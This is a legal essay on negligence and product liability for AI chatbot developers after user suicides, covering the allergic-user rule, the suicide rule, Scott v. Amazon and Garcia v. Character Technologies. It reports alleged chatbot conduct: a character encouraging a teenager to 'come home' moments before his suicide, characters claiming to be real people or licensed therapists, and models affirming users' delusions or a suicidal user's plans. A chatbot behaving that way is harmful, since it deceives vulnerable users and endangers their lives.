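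Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, add suits against fast-food and social media companies to the list. These companies have often persuaded courts that the plaintiff's existing propensities were to blame, that suicide or crime was not foreseeable enough, or that the risk was too obvious to need a warning. But Knox and colleagues found that several courts had recently treated failure-to-warn claims in early-stage cases as potentially viable, at least where the company demonstrably knew of the danger and did nothing.

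Defendants have won many of these cases, but the wins give developers less legal authority than their number suggests. Courts resolved many of the older media cases on free speech grounds, so they never had to decide what a publisher owes to susceptible people. In *Olivia N. v. National Broadcasting Company* (1981), the plaintiff alleged that the network knew of studies showing that susceptible viewers might imitate televised violence, but she lost under the First Amendment. The two rulings that did address duty also relied partly on free speech. Croskey required a higher degree of foreseeability because the defendants were artists, and Nelson thought a Kentucky court would prefer to find no duty because that would avoid a constitutional problem. If a court decides that a chatbot's output is not protected speech, as the plaintiff argued in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, part of the reasoning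 in both rulings would not apply.

### The allergic-user rule

A separate line of product liability cases is more favorable to people injured by ordinary products. Under section 2, comment k of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a seller must warn about an ingredient if a substantial number of people are allergic to it and consumers generally either do not know of the danger or would not expect the ingredient in the product. The number that counts as substantial is smaller when the harm is more severe.

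A California appeal court applied the rule in *Livingston v. Marie Callenders, Inc* (1999). David Livingston alleged that he told a waitress he had asthma and asked whether the vegetable soup contained monosodium glutamate (MSG), a flavour enhancer. She assured him that it did not, but it did, and he alleged that he suffered cardiac arrest and brain damage. The trial judge dismissed his product claim because there was "nothing wrong with the soup", and the jury found that the restaurant had not been negligent. The appeal court ordered a new trial limited to strict liability for failure to warn. A jury would have to decide whether enough people react to MSG, whether diners would expect it in that soup, and whether the restaurant knew or should have known of the danger.

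The makers of such products like to argue that the defect is in the customer. The Wisconsin Supreme Court (2001) rejected that argument in *Green v. Smith & Nephew*, a case about a health care worker who became allergic to latex gloves. The judges accepted that people with extremely rare reactions usually lose, but they called this "a frequent evidentiary shortcoming" and not a legal bar. Such a plaintiff typically cannot show that the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The figures that they collected leave a wide gap between winning and losing claims:

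| Product | How common the reaction was | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Latex gloves | 5 to 17 percent of users | Verdict for the user upheld |
| Isocyanates (industrial chemicals) | 5 percent of people exposed in one case, 7 percent in another | Enough evidence for a jury |
| Raw oysters containing bacteria | 0.6 to 1.9 people in 100,000 | Claim failed |
| Hair relaxer | 4 complaints in 7 million applications | Claim failed |
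| Fingernail glue | 1 report in over 1 million products sold | Claim failed |
| Shampoo | 3 reports in 225 million products sold | Claim failed |

The bottom three rows count only reported reactions, so the true rates were probably higher. After *Green*, Wisconsin's legislature passed a product liability statute that borrows from the Third Restatement, as Foley & Lardner's *The Wisconsin Supreme Court Keeps Wisconsin Weird and Applies the Common Law* explains, so the case is no longer the final authority there.

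A duty to susceptible users can depend on how serious the harm is, as well as on what share of users is at risk. New York judges in *Kaempfe v. Lehn & Fink* found no duty to a tiny fraction of customers, but they quoted a treatise under which a maker may need to take precautions if the consequences are "serious enough". *McKinney v. Revlon, Inc* (1992) repeats an older California rule that a seller who knows of a hidden danger must warn the people at risk "even though few in number". The seriousness of death therefore helps the families in the chatbot suits.

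The size of a chatbot's user base may also help plaintiffs. Comment k refers to a substantial number of people, while courts have mostly compared percentages, and a small percentage of an enormous user base can be a large number of people. If a chatbot with 500 million users seriously harmed one in 50,000 of them, roughly the upper rate for the oysters, it would harm 10,000 people. No court seems to have had to choose between the two measures for a product of that size. OpenAI has also published estimates of how many of its users show signs of a crisis, so it could hardly claim not to know about the group.

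The duty to unusually susceptible users may cover psychological vulnerability. Turner, the judge who wrote the *Livingston* opinion, quotes a federal appeals court that described the duty as one towards consumers who are "unusually susceptible to injury" and called allergies "the classic example", which implies that there are others. Nelson could find no decision that extended strict liability to words or pictures, which is an obstacle to strict liability for a chatbot's replies but not to a negligence claim. The Kentucky duty to warn that he applied in *Watters* also works much like the allergic-user rule, since both depend on a danger that the maker knows and the user does not. The two lines of authority are easier to reconcile than they first appear, because Sheila Watters never showed that Dungeons & Dragons endangered any identifiable group of players, whereas a plaintiff suing over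 a chatbot might be able to show this.

The rule may still not help such a plaintiff much, because it normally requires only a warning. According to a passage quoted in *Mountain v. Procter and Gamble Company*, the shampoo case, a maker need not change a formula that is safe for the overwhelming majority, but may have to warn the few whom it knows the product will seriously injure. With a warning, Livingston could have avoided the soup. But a man who already believes that a chatbot has chosen him for a mission is unlikely to be put off by a notice on the login page, and if he would have ignored it, its absence did not cause his injury. The notice might have worked before he formed that belief, or if his wife had seen it.

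Publicity also weakens the duty to warn. In the D.C. Circuit's *Mills v. Giant of Maryland, LLC*, lactose-intolerant customers wanted warnings on milk. The court refused because it is widely known that milk upsets some people's stomachs, and it also said that mild, temporary harm might not require a warning. After three years of headlines about chatbots and delusions, developers can argue that the risk from chatbots is widely known too. That argument is stronger against a user hurt in 2026 than against one hurt in 2024.

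### A fixed work and an individual reply

Nelson's practical argument depended on the fact that TSR, as a publisher of parlor games, sold the same booklets to everyone, learned nothing about the people who opened them, and could not have changed them for one boy. Similarly, Osbourne could not have recorded a gentler album for John McCollum alone.

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he left hospital last week after a manic episode, then asks whether the number plates he keeps seeing are a message. A novelist asks the same question on behalf of a character. The developer can design the model to answer the man more carefully without making its answer to the novelist any worse. So withdrawing the product is no longer the only way to protect fragile users. This matters under California's test for duty because, as Croskey himself noted, judges may require less foreseeability where a defendant can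 prevent the harm by simple means.

The exchange also looks more like *Livingston* than *McCollum*. The diner in *Livingston* described his condition, asked about the danger and got an answer meant for him. Knox and colleagues hypothesize that a companion's intimate knowledge of its user, together with the user's attachment to it, could make it more persuasive than an ordinary language model.

Still, plaintiffs should not rely too heavily on Croskey's sentence about "dynamic interaction". He was explaining why *Weirum* did not help the McCollums, and he did not hold that interaction creates a duty by itself. The radio station had urged its listeners to do something dangerous, whereas a chatbot may spend weeks agreeing with a user without ever urging him to do anything. The jury also found for the restaurant on Livingston's negligence claim, so proving that a customer disclosed his condition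 does not guarantee a win.

Developers can also reply that duty should not depend on what one customer in many thousands discloses. Nobody would say that TSR took on a new duty if a player wrote to it about his depression. Employees don't read most chats, and a disclosure may be a joke or part of a story, or may be 400 messages back. A duty that begins with disclosure could also reward companies that learn less about their users by giving their models no memory or never checking chats for signs of illness.

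These are good points, but most of them concern breach. When California judges decide duty, they ask about the general category of conduct, and it is predictable that some users will tell a conversational product that they are ill. The developer decides in advance how the model will respond to all of them. Whether the developer should have caught one ambiguous remark in a long chat is a question for the jury, which can find that the developer took reasonable care.

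The speech argument is harder to answer. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), while the McCollum case was before the trial judge, CBS's lawyers said that Osbourne was no more responsible for his listeners' responses than Shakespeare was for the responses of people who hear Hamlet's soliloquy. A developer would add that the easiest way to avoid liability is to make the model refuse to discuss death or despair with anyone. Tailoring replies to each user reduces this problem only to the extent that the model can tell who is at risk. Suppose one user in 1,000 is at risk, and a screening system catches 90 percent of those users and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. Among a million users, it would flag 900 who are at risk and 19,980 who are not, or about 22 mistakes for every correct flag.

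How much that matters depends on what the chatbot does after a flag. If it ends the conversation, thousands of grieving people and crime writers lose something valuable, and Croskey's worry about art that offends nobody applies to chatbots too. But they lose very little if the flag only makes the model less likely to agree with them. A court weighing the burden of a duty would need to know which response the plaintiff is asking for.

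A user who never mentioned his illness, and whose messages gave no sign of it, has a much weaker case. The developer could not have identified him as unusually susceptible, just as TSR could not have identified Johnny Burnett. He would have to prove that the product endangered a substantial group of people like him, and that the developer knew or should have known this.

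## Scott v. Amazon: when a suicide ends the seller's responsibility

A family can prove that a developer breached a duty to their vulnerable relative and still lose if he died by suicide. The developer can argue that the suicide was a superseding cause, a later act that ends the earlier wrongdoer's responsibility. American courts long accepted this argument almost automatically, and Nelson gave it in *Watters* as a further reason to rule for the publisher of Dungeons & Dragons. In February 2026, the Washington Supreme Court rejected the argument in *Scott v. Amazon*, a case about four people who died by suicide after buying a lethal chemical on Amazon's website.

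### What makes a cause superseding

In every case of this kind, the death has at least two factual causes, the defendant's conduct and the act of the person who died. Courts have several ways of deciding whether that act relieves the defendant of liability.

The most common test is foreseeability. A builder who leaves a trench unlit is liable if a jogger swerves round a dog and falls in, because that kind of accident is foreseeable. He is probably not liable if one stranger throws another into the trench during a fight.

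The Restatement (Third) of Torts uses a narrower test. Under section 29, a defendant is liable only for harm that results from the risks that made the conduct wrongful, and section 34 applies the same limit when someone else's independent act is also a cause. Suppose a customer stops to photograph a puddle that a shop has left on its floor, and a thief takes her purse. The shop isn't liable for the stolen purse, because leaving the puddle was careless due to the risk that someone might slip. This is true even though shops can foresee theft and the customer would have walked on if there had been no puddle.

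The same reasoning can help a plaintiff. A security company that forgets to lock a warehouse cannot avoid liability by blaming the burglar, because leaving the door open was careless precisely because of the risk of burglary. Likewise, if a hospital has a duty to stop a patient from harming himself, it is not excused because he harmed himself. A suicide that follows a train crash is harder to classify, since railways do not run trains carefully in order to prevent suicides.

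### The suicide rule and the uncontrollable impulse

The leading early case is *Scheffer v. Railroad Company*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1881. A passenger injured in a train collision in Virginia became "disordered in mind and body" and died by suicide about eight months later. The Court held that his own act was the proximate cause of his death, so his estate could not recover damages for it from the railway. If the shock had instead caused a fatal stroke, the thin-skull rule would have helped his family's claim.

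Lawyers call this the suicide rule. California's version dates from 1960, when a state appeal court decided *Tate v. Canonica*. Duniway wrote the opinion, which addressed a question no reported California case had answered. A widow and her children alleged that the defendants had threatened and accused her husband in front of friends, relatives and business associates until he became disturbed and killed himself. They pleaded both deliberate harassment and negligence. The defendants argued that a suicide always breaks the chain of causation.

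Duniway disagreed. English law had once treated suicide as a felony and let the Crown take the dead man's goods, and he thought judges in the early civil cases had shared this disapproval of suicide without saying so. Suicide had never been a crime in California, so he felt free to reconsider the rule.

Duniway held that if a defendant meant to cause serious distress, and the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide, the family could recover even if the act was deliberate and nobody could have foreseen it. A defendant who was only negligent is not liable if the person who died understood what he was doing and could have stopped himself, but may be liable if the negligence caused a mental illness that led to "an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide". Some courts were stricter and required proof that the person did not know what he was doing. Duniway thought this too narrow given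 what was by then known about mental illness, because a person may know what he is doing and still be unable to stop himself.

The Tates did not win outright. They had not stated in their complaint whether the husband had acted on such an impulse, so the court let them rewrite it.

No witness can see whether an impulse was resistible, so a jury has to infer it from how the person behaved beforehand. The California courts have been fairly flexible about how long after the injury the suicide can occur, at least in pension cases. Duniway relied on one in which it occurred some nine years later.

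### Hospitals, jails and the pastors in Nally

Hospitals could not rely on the suicide rule to the same extent. As Duniway noted, courts held them liable for failing to guard patients whose illness made self-harm likely, without asking whether the patient's act was voluntary. Jails have a similar duty, because prisoners depend on their jailers for protection.

In 1988 the California Supreme Court refused to extend the hospital cases to a church. Kenneth Nally, 24, belonged to a Protestant congregation in Los Angeles County that had more than 10,000 members and about 30 counsellors on staff. In March 1979 he survived a suicide attempt and told two pastors from his hospital bed that he was sorry it had failed. They told nobody, apparently because they assumed the hospital staff already knew how unstable he was. He died less than three weeks later.

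Kenneth Nally's parents argued that anyone who counsels a suicidal person has a duty to refer that person to a mental health professional. The trial judge ended the case after hearing their evidence, and Lucas (1988) upheld that decision in *Nally v. Grace Community Church*. California's highest court had previously imposed a duty to prevent suicide only where the defendant had a special relationship with the person, as a hospital has with a patient on its psychiatric ward. "Mere foreseeability of the harm or knowledge of the danger" did not create such a relationship.

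*Nally* may be the most useful California case for a chatbot developer, because a developer that owes no duty does not need to argue about superseding cause. Unlike a psychiatric ward, a developer has no control over the user's surroundings. But some of Lucas's reasons would not apply to a company. He worried about stifling "all gratuitous or religious counseling", and he cited a legislative trend towards protecting people who help others without charge. He also thought the link between the pastors' conduct and the death "tenuous at best". They had encouraged Nally to see doctors, five physicians and a psychiatrist had examined him in his last weeks, and his parents had turned down psychiatric hospitalization.

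A developer whose model failed to alert anyone is in much the same position as the pastors in *Nally*. If the model encouraged the user to die, as some families allege, the claim is that the product caused harm, and *Nally* is a much weaker defence.

### Corr and Wickersham: towards ordinary foreseeability

In 1996 defective machinery at work caused a metal panel to strike Thomas Corr on the head. He became deeply depressed and died by suicide in 2002. His employer admitted liability for the accident but not for the death, according to *Work related suicide* by the law firm CMS.

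The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, ruled for his widow in 2008. Depression was a foreseeable result of the accident, and she did not have to show that suicide was foreseeable too, as Thompsons' *House of Lords held that death by suicide caused by employers* explains. This resembles the thin-skull rule. The judges made no deduction for contributory negligence, although some thought one might be appropriate in other cases.

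Corr's state of mind still mattered. In a passage quoted in *Corr v IBC Vehicles Ltd*, Lord Bingham said that it would be unfair to make a defendant pay for "a voluntary, informed decision" by an adult of sound mind. Oliphant (2008), in *Corr v IBC [2008] UKHL 13* summarised the result by saying that Corr's actions were not voluntary enough to defeat the claim. Corr was not insane, and his widow would probably have lost in a court that required delirium. But the ruling does not help the family of someone who chose to die while mentally well.

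The South Carolina Supreme Court went further in a case about a car crash. John Wickersham suffered facial injuries and chronic pain, and died by suicide about 18 months later. His widow sued Ford, claiming that a defective airbag system had made his injuries worse, and a federal jury awarded her $4.65 million, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter. Ford appealed, and the federal appeals court asked the state supreme court whether South Carolina had an exception to the suicide rule for uncontrollable impulses.

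Few (2020), in *Wickersham v. Ford Motor Company*, held that the state had no general suicide rule and so needed no exception to one. The judge first decides whether the suicide was so unexpected that no reasonable jury could call it foreseeable. If it was not, the jury decides foreseeability and factual cause. To prove factual cause, the widow had to show that the airbag's design worsened her husband's injuries, that this caused him pain he would not otherwise have had, that the pain produced an uncontrollable impulse, and that he acted on it involuntarily.

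The impulse test survived as part of factual cause, which is an odd place for it. If a man in constant pain calmly decides to die, and would not have done so without the pain, the pain is a factual cause of his death by any ordinary definition.

Families in South Carolina have also lost cases under the ordinary foreseeability test. In the earlier cases that Few cited, judges had ruled that the suicide was unforeseeable as a matter of law. One involved a pharmacy that illegally sold sedatives to a man who became addicted to them, and another involved a 17-year-old who died in a jail cell shortly after his arrest. But when Mrs. Wickersham's case went back to the federal trial court, the judge again refused to overturn her verdict.

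### What the families said Amazon knew

Halverson (2026), a Seattle Times reporter, counted at least ten lawsuits over the same chemical since 2022, brought after deaths in 28 families. The four people in *Scott* were aged 17 to 27 and died between April 2020 and May 2021.

Whitener (2026) summarised the complaints for the majority in *Scott v. Amazon.com, Inc*. According to them, bereaved parents began telling Amazon's customer service about such deaths in 2018, and a national data system started to report a spike in 2019. Amazon allegedly complied with restrictions on the product in other countries, received a letter about it from Congress, and knew of a New York Times investigation. The rival marketplaces eBay and Etsy dropped the product in 2019 and 2020. In March 2021 the Food and Drug Administration wrote to Amazon and one supplier. The supplier stopped selling at once, but Amazon allegedly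 sold other brands until at least October 2022.

The families also alleged that Amazon had made the danger worse. They said that the product had no household use at the purity Amazon sold, and that Amazon did not check buyers' ages. They also said that when people viewed the product, Amazon's recommendation system showed them other items that would help in a suicide, and that the company sent them reminder emails. Amazon also allegedly deleted reviews in which grieving relatives warned other customers.

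The courts have so far ruled only on Amazon's motions to dismiss, so no jury has heard these claims. The evidence of Amazon's knowledge may also prove stronger for some deaths than for others, because only one of the four people died after the Food and Drug Administration's letter.

### How the courts ruled

The state trial judges let the suits go ahead. In a parallel federal case over two other deaths, *McCarthy v. Amazon*, Judge James Robart dismissed the claims in 2023. He accepted Amazon's argument that a seller is liable under Washington's product liability statute only if the product is defective.

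In November 2024 a state appeals court also ruled for Amazon, but for different reasons. It found that the statute does not require a defect, and so openly disagreed with Robart, as the law firm Dechert (2024) noted. But in *Ruth Scott v. Amazon.com*, Hazelrigg (2024) held that sellers have no duty to protect buyers from their own intentional misuse of a product. The court also thought a 1930 state Supreme Court decision required it to treat the suicides as superseding causes.

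The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the *McCarthy* appeal nine days later and put it aside the next day. On February 19, 2026 the Washington Supreme Court unanimously revived the state suits. The Ninth Circuit's *McCarthy v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2026), an unpublished ruling, revived the federal one three weeks later. Its judges added that a jury could decide whether a better warning would have put one of the buyers off. (A claim over the deleted reviews had already failed in the federal trial court under Section 230, and the families did not appeal that point.)

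### From the taxi to the hospital

In the 1930 decision, *Arsnow v. Red Top Cab*, a taxi had badly injured Harvey Arsnow, who died by suicide shortly after his suit against the company ended in a mistrial. His widow lost because she could not show that he had acted in delirium or frenzy, or on an uncontrollable impulse that his injuries had caused.

Whitener found that *Arsnow* did not control a case like this one, though she did not overrule it. She relied on *Hunt v. King County* (1971), in which a hospital knew that a patient was suicidal before it was careless with him. The *Hunt* judges called his illness "a condition the known existence of which creates a duty to safeguard" him. A hospital that leaves a suicidal patient unguarded is careless because of the risk of suicide, whereas a taxi driver's carelessness has nothing to do with that risk. Whitener thought the families' claim resembled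 the one in *Hunt* because they alleged that Amazon knew of the danger before it sold the product.

This is a bigger step than the opinion suggests. The hospital knew about one particular patient. The facts Whitener lists, if true, show that Amazon knew some of its customers were suicidal, but none of them is about Mikael Scott or the other three. The allegation that the product had no household use may connect Amazon's general knowledge to these four people. If that is right, an order from a private home was itself a warning sign.

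Whitener held that Amazon had a duty to take reasonable care to avoid the foreseeable harm of selling the product, and that a jury should decide whether suicide was within the scope of that duty. Amazon objected that a retailer could then face liability after a single report of misuse, and that there was no principled way to decide how many reports would be enough. Whitener replied that Amazon could still raise misuse as a defence later. That is a reasonable answer to a motion to dismiss, but it leaves open the number of reports required, whereas judges in the allergy cases at least had percentages to compare.

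Three other justices wrote separately. Justice Mungia wanted to abolish the suicide rule. He argued that it belongs to a time when any fault by the injured person defeated the whole claim. Washington's legislature replaced that system with comparative fault in 1973, which leaves less reason for a rule that gives the family nothing.

Mungia also argued that suicide is never voluntary in the legal sense, because unbearable pain forces the decision. He compared suicide to a confession signed to stop electric shocks. The comparison is imperfect, because the person who wants the confession also gives the shocks, while a seller may have had nothing to do with the buyer's pain. Justice Gordon McCloud agreed with most of his opinion but objected that he was replacing one blanket rule with another. She would let a jury decide in each case whether the suicide was a superseding cause. Her view seems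 better, since some suicides are impossible to foresee and some may be deliberate.

Justice González thought that a jury that believed the allegations about recommendations could find Amazon's conduct reckless or intentional, not just negligent. A finding of intent could decide a case in California, where the impulse test does not apply if the defendant intended to cause injury. Recklessness would not be enough under *Tate*, though, and a plaintiff would find it hard to show that a chatbot company meant to distress its users.

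The majority did not reject the suicide rule, although Mungia would have. A Washington family whose relative dies by suicide after an ordinary car crash still has to overcome *Arsnow*. A torts blog post, *Washington Court allows claim against Amazon based on plaintiffs' decedent's suicide* (2026), wrongly reports that the court rejected the rule.

### Which user's family has the better case?

The two approaches can give opposite results on the same chat logs. Suppose two families each sue for negligence after a relative's suicide. In the first case, a man tells a chatbot over ten weeks that he intends to die. He is calm and settles his debts, and the chatbot praises his clarity. In the second, a woman with no psychiatric history comes to believe, with a chatbot's encouragement, that her neighbours are replacing her family. She stops sleeping and becomes psychotic, but she never mentions suicide.

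Under the older rule, the woman's family has the better case. Her psychosis is good evidence of an uncontrollable impulse, and the sicker she was, the stronger that evidence is. The man's orderly preparations suggest that he could have stopped himself, so a court may well treat his death as his own choice.

Under the newer rule, the man's family has the better case because he told the chatbot what he was going to do. The messages that made his decision look deliberate are now evidence that the developer had warning of it. The woman's family would have to argue that her delusions and sleeplessness should have alerted the developer to a risk of suicide. That argument is plausible but needs expert evidence.

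Under the older rule, as applied in Duniway, severe illness helps a plaintiff only if the defendant's negligence caused the illness that produced the impulse. If the woman had been psychotic before she opened the app, her family would have to prove that the conversations made her worse, and the developer would argue that she would have died anyway.

The older rule also tends to make the developer's defenses conflict. To show that the suicide was a superseding cause, the developer has to portray the user as able to think clearly and control himself, but to show that the chatbot was not a factual cause, it often has to portray him as too ill for anything to have helped. Under the newer rule, the developer can stress the user's illness more freely, unless its own records show that it knew about the illness at the time.

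Much will therefore depend on what counts as a developer's knowledge. A chatbot company usually has less general warning than Amazon allegedly had, because most people use chatbots for ordinary purposes and opening an account doesn't suggest a risk of suicide. But it may know far more about an individual user than a retailer learns from an order. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group that filed a friend-of-the-court brief in *Scott*, argued that Amazon's data collection gives it greater insight into how customers are likely to use products (EPIC, *Washington Supreme Court Allows Suicide Kit Lawsuit Against Amazon to Proceed*). Chat logs would support that argument better than shopping data does. Still, the warnings that Amazon allegedly ignored were mostly letters and complaints to its staff, so *Scott* leaves open whether messages that only software has processed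 would count as knowledge.

### Which states follow which rule

The suicide rule still prevails in the United States, but more courts are abandoning it, according to *Nevada Supreme Court abandons "suicide rule" and adopts proximate cause analysis* (2025), a post on the same torts blog. Lee, who wrote the Nevada decision, declined to adopt the rule in medical malpractice cases and did not rule on products, so the decision was narrower than the post's title suggests. Several other states are also hard to classify because their judges have ruled on only one type of defendant.

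| State | Effect of a suicide on a negligence claim | Main authority |
|---|---|---|
| California | Ends the claim unless the negligence caused an uncontrollable impulse | *Tate v. Canonica* (appeal court, 1960) |
| New York | Ends the claim unless the negligence caused an uncontrollable impulse | *Cauverien v. De Metz* (trial court, 1959) |
| Kentucky | Ends the claim, in a federal court's reading of state law | *Watters v. TSR* (1990) |
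| Washington | Impulse test after an ordinary accident; jury decides if the seller allegedly knew of the risk | *Arsnow* (1930); *Scott v. Amazon* (2026) |
| South Carolina | Depends on foreseeability, which the judge considers before the jury | *Wickersham v. Ford* (2020) |
| Tennessee | Depends on foreseeability in medical malpractice cases | *White v. Lawrence* (1998) |
| Nevada | Depends on foreseeability in medical malpractice cases | *Bourne v. Valdes* (2025) |

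California matters most for chatbots, because at least nine of the suits against OpenAI are in its state courts. *Tate* favours the company whenever the user seemed to know what he was doing and to be in control. But Duniway expressly left open whether a truly voluntary suicide still ends liability if the defendant should reasonably have foreseen it. He noted that under California law a third person's foreseeable act does not usually release the original wrongdoer, and thought it arguable that the same should be true of the act of the person who died.

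## Garcia v. Character Technologies: the first ruling on a chatbot death

Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died by suicide in Florida in February 2024 after ten months of conversations on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), she told a Senate subcommittee that hers was the first wrongful death suit in the United States against an AI company over a suicide. In *Order* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let all but one of Garcia's claims proceed. The parties agreed to settle before a jury heard any of them.

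### What Garcia alleged

Conway had to accept Garcia's account as true for her ruling, and no court has tested it since. According to that account, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas built a conversational language model at Google, which refused to release it on safety grounds. They left in 2021 and founded Character Technologies. Its app lets users chat with "Characters", which may imitate celebrities, people from fiction or a job interviewer. The app was rated for ages 12 and up in the app stores until the summer of 2024. That August, Google rehired both founders in a $2.7 billion deal that included a licence to the company's model.

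Setzer started using the app in April 2023. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and the conversations became romantic and sexual. Garcia alleged that he was addicted within a couple of months. He spent more time alone in his room, quit the school basketball team and wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without one of the characters. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder, but did not know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and told the character he could come home to her right now. The reply encouraged him to, and he died moments later.

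Garcia's lawyers, from the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project, also alleged in their *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship, Negligence, Filial Loss of Consortium* (2024) that during a 2023 chat, Setzer repeatedly expressed a wish to die and the character turned the conversation to sex.

They argued that adolescents in general have weaker impulse control and judgment, that the company marketed the app to them anyway, and that it knew the app would harm "a significant number of its minor customers". They did not present him as an unusual child, so they avoided the difficulty that Sheila Watters faced when she sued on behalf of "mentally fragile persons". If a company offers a product to 12-year-olds, the ordinary immaturity of a 14-year-old is not a hidden weakness. An adult with a psychiatric history could not make this argument as easily.

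### The app as a product

Garcia's strict liability claims depended on whether Character.AI was a product or, as the company said, a service. Florida's supreme court has adopted a section of the Second Restatement that gives only tangible examples of products, such as a car or a chair. Conway therefore looked at how other courts had treated software.

Courts had generally held that ideas, words and images are not products, as the Sixth Circuit did in *Watters*. They disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. Conway found a Florida trial court's 2022 ruling on the ride-hailing company Lyft most helpful. The plaintiff claimed that the design of Lyft's app had distracted a driver and caused a crash, and the court treated the app as a product because the claim did not concern ideas the app expressed.

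Garcia had objected to the app's content, specifically the sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide. She had also objected to its design, saying that the app did not verify ages, gave users no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had characters that imitated human mannerisms such as stuttering and saying "Uhm". Conway held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, but not so far as they arose from "ideas or expressions within the app".

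The distinction between design and content is easy to apply to age checks but harder to apply to a chatbot's manner of writing, which consists of words. Suppose a model's replies convince a manic user that he is a prophet. His lawyers would blame the training that rewarded agreement, which is a design choice, and the developer would blame the idea that he is a prophet, which is content. Both descriptions would be accurate. Conway did not have to choose between them, because Garcia had alleged enough defects that were clearly matters of design.

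The judge wrote that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". If that were enough to turn a complaint about content into one about design, almost no complaint would still be about content, since every reply is possible only because of how someone built the model. The Lyft ruling offers little support for going that far, because the driver's distraction did not depend on what any message meant.

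A Florida state court could also reject her reading of Florida law.

### A duty without custody

On the negligence claim, the company argued that it owed Setzer no duty because it had no special relationship with him. In Florida, as in *Nally*, a duty to prevent someone's suicide ordinarily depends on custody and control of that person. Garcia conceded that the company never had physical custody of her son. Her lawyers argued that control over an app aimed at minors was enough, but Conway noted that they cited no authority for this.

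Conway found a duty on a different basis. In *McCain v. Florida Power Corporation* (1992), the Florida Supreme Court held that a duty arises "whenever a human endeavor creates a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others". The defendant must also be able to control the risk. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew about the dangers of this kind of model before the launch. Conway held that, on those allegations, they had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and were able to control that risk, so they had a duty to reduce it or take precautions against it.

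This reasoning does not depend on what the company knew about Setzer, or even on his age. A vulnerable adult in Florida could make the same argument if he could show that the developer should have foreseen a general danger. His own history would matter later, when a jury considered breach and causation.

But the passage is short, and Conway did not explain why the general rule in *McCain* should prevail over the custody cases, which are specifically about suicide. The best explanation, which also limits *Nally*, is probably that the defendants in those cases failed to prevent a death, whereas Garcia accused the company of helping to cause one.

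### Warnings, deception and distress

The company challenged the failure-to-warn claim because Garcia had not alleged that she habitually monitored her son's apps or read their warnings. Conway knew of no authority requiring such an allegation. It was enough for Garcia to allege that she would have kept him off the app if she had known of the danger. The claim therefore depends on what Garcia would have done, not on whether a warning would have deterred Setzer.

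Garcia also sued under Florida's statute against deceptive trade practices. She alleged that many characters insisted they were real people when users asked, and that some presented themselves as licensed therapists. Conway let the claim proceed because Garcia had alleged that Setzer thought the characters were real. She noted that Garcia had never specifically alleged that he believed the therapists were licensed.

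Two other claims, negligence per se and unjust enrichment, survived with less discussion. Negligence per se lets a plaintiff use the breach of a statute to prove negligence. Garcia relied on a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for a child under 16. Conway let the claim proceed after noting that both sides had offered only conclusory statements about whether the chats did this. The unjust enrichment claim concerned the company's subscription fees and its use of Setzer's data.

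Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and she did not allow Garcia to rewrite it. Florida requires outrageous conduct, which typically means offensive physical contact, and all of Setzer's interactions took place through a device. The conduct was also directed at him, and his mother was not present. A surviving user who sued for his own distress could overcome the second objection but not the first. This tort is therefore of little use to chatbot users in Florida, even if a developer deliberately exploited a known weakness.

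### Google's part

Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI. But a component maker can be liable if the component is defective and causes the harm, or if the maker takes a substantial part in integrating it into the product and the integration creates the defect. Garcia alleged that the underlying model was "invented and initially built at Google", and that Google later supplied cloud computing without which the app would not exist. Conway thought these allegations were enough. She added that it would not have been enough to allege that the founders had used similar technology that Google had already made public.

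She also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted the company's wrongdoing. Aiding and abetting requires both actual knowledge and substantial assistance. As evidence of knowledge, Garcia pointed to Google employees' own research on the dangers of such models. On assistance, the US Supreme Court had held in 2023 that Twitter had not substantially assisted terrorists by offering them the same service as everyone else. Conway distinguished that case because Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs.

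The facts might have looked different at trial. In a sworn declaration from August 2025, which Garcia attached to her Senate testimony, Shazeer stated that the model contained no proprietary Google code or data. If true, that would have seriously weakened the theory that Google supplied a component. He also stated that Microsoft and Oracle had provided most of the company's computing power until March 2023, but this would have helped Google less because Setzer joined the platform in April and the company signed its agreement with Google Cloud in May.

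### The free speech defence

The defendants' main argument was that the First Amendment barred the claims, which would have ended the whole case had the court accepted it. The First Amendment limits government restrictions on speech, and it can bar a tort claim because a court that awards damages for speech is also restricting it. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?* quotes the company telling the court that judges had consistently dismissed negligence and product claims against media and technology companies on this ground.

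The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* recounts that Garcia's lawyers cited a 1983 appeal about a talking cat called Blackie to show that a chatbot has no constitutional rights. Conway cited the same case in a footnote. The company relied instead on its users' rights to receive speech as well as to speak. Conway accepted that it could assert those rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of young men the seller could not serve.

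To support listeners' rights, she quoted the 1979 Florida ruling on the boy allegedly "intoxicated" by television violence. The judge in that case had written that the public's access to programmes should not depend on people who are "particularly sensitive or insensitive". Croskey raised the same concern about music in *McCollum*.

The users' rights mattered only if the output was speech, and Conway thought the company had argued that point badly. It had compared its characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court protects because they communicate ideas, but had not explained why the comparison held. Conway wanted to know whether the words a language model strings together are expressive in the same way.

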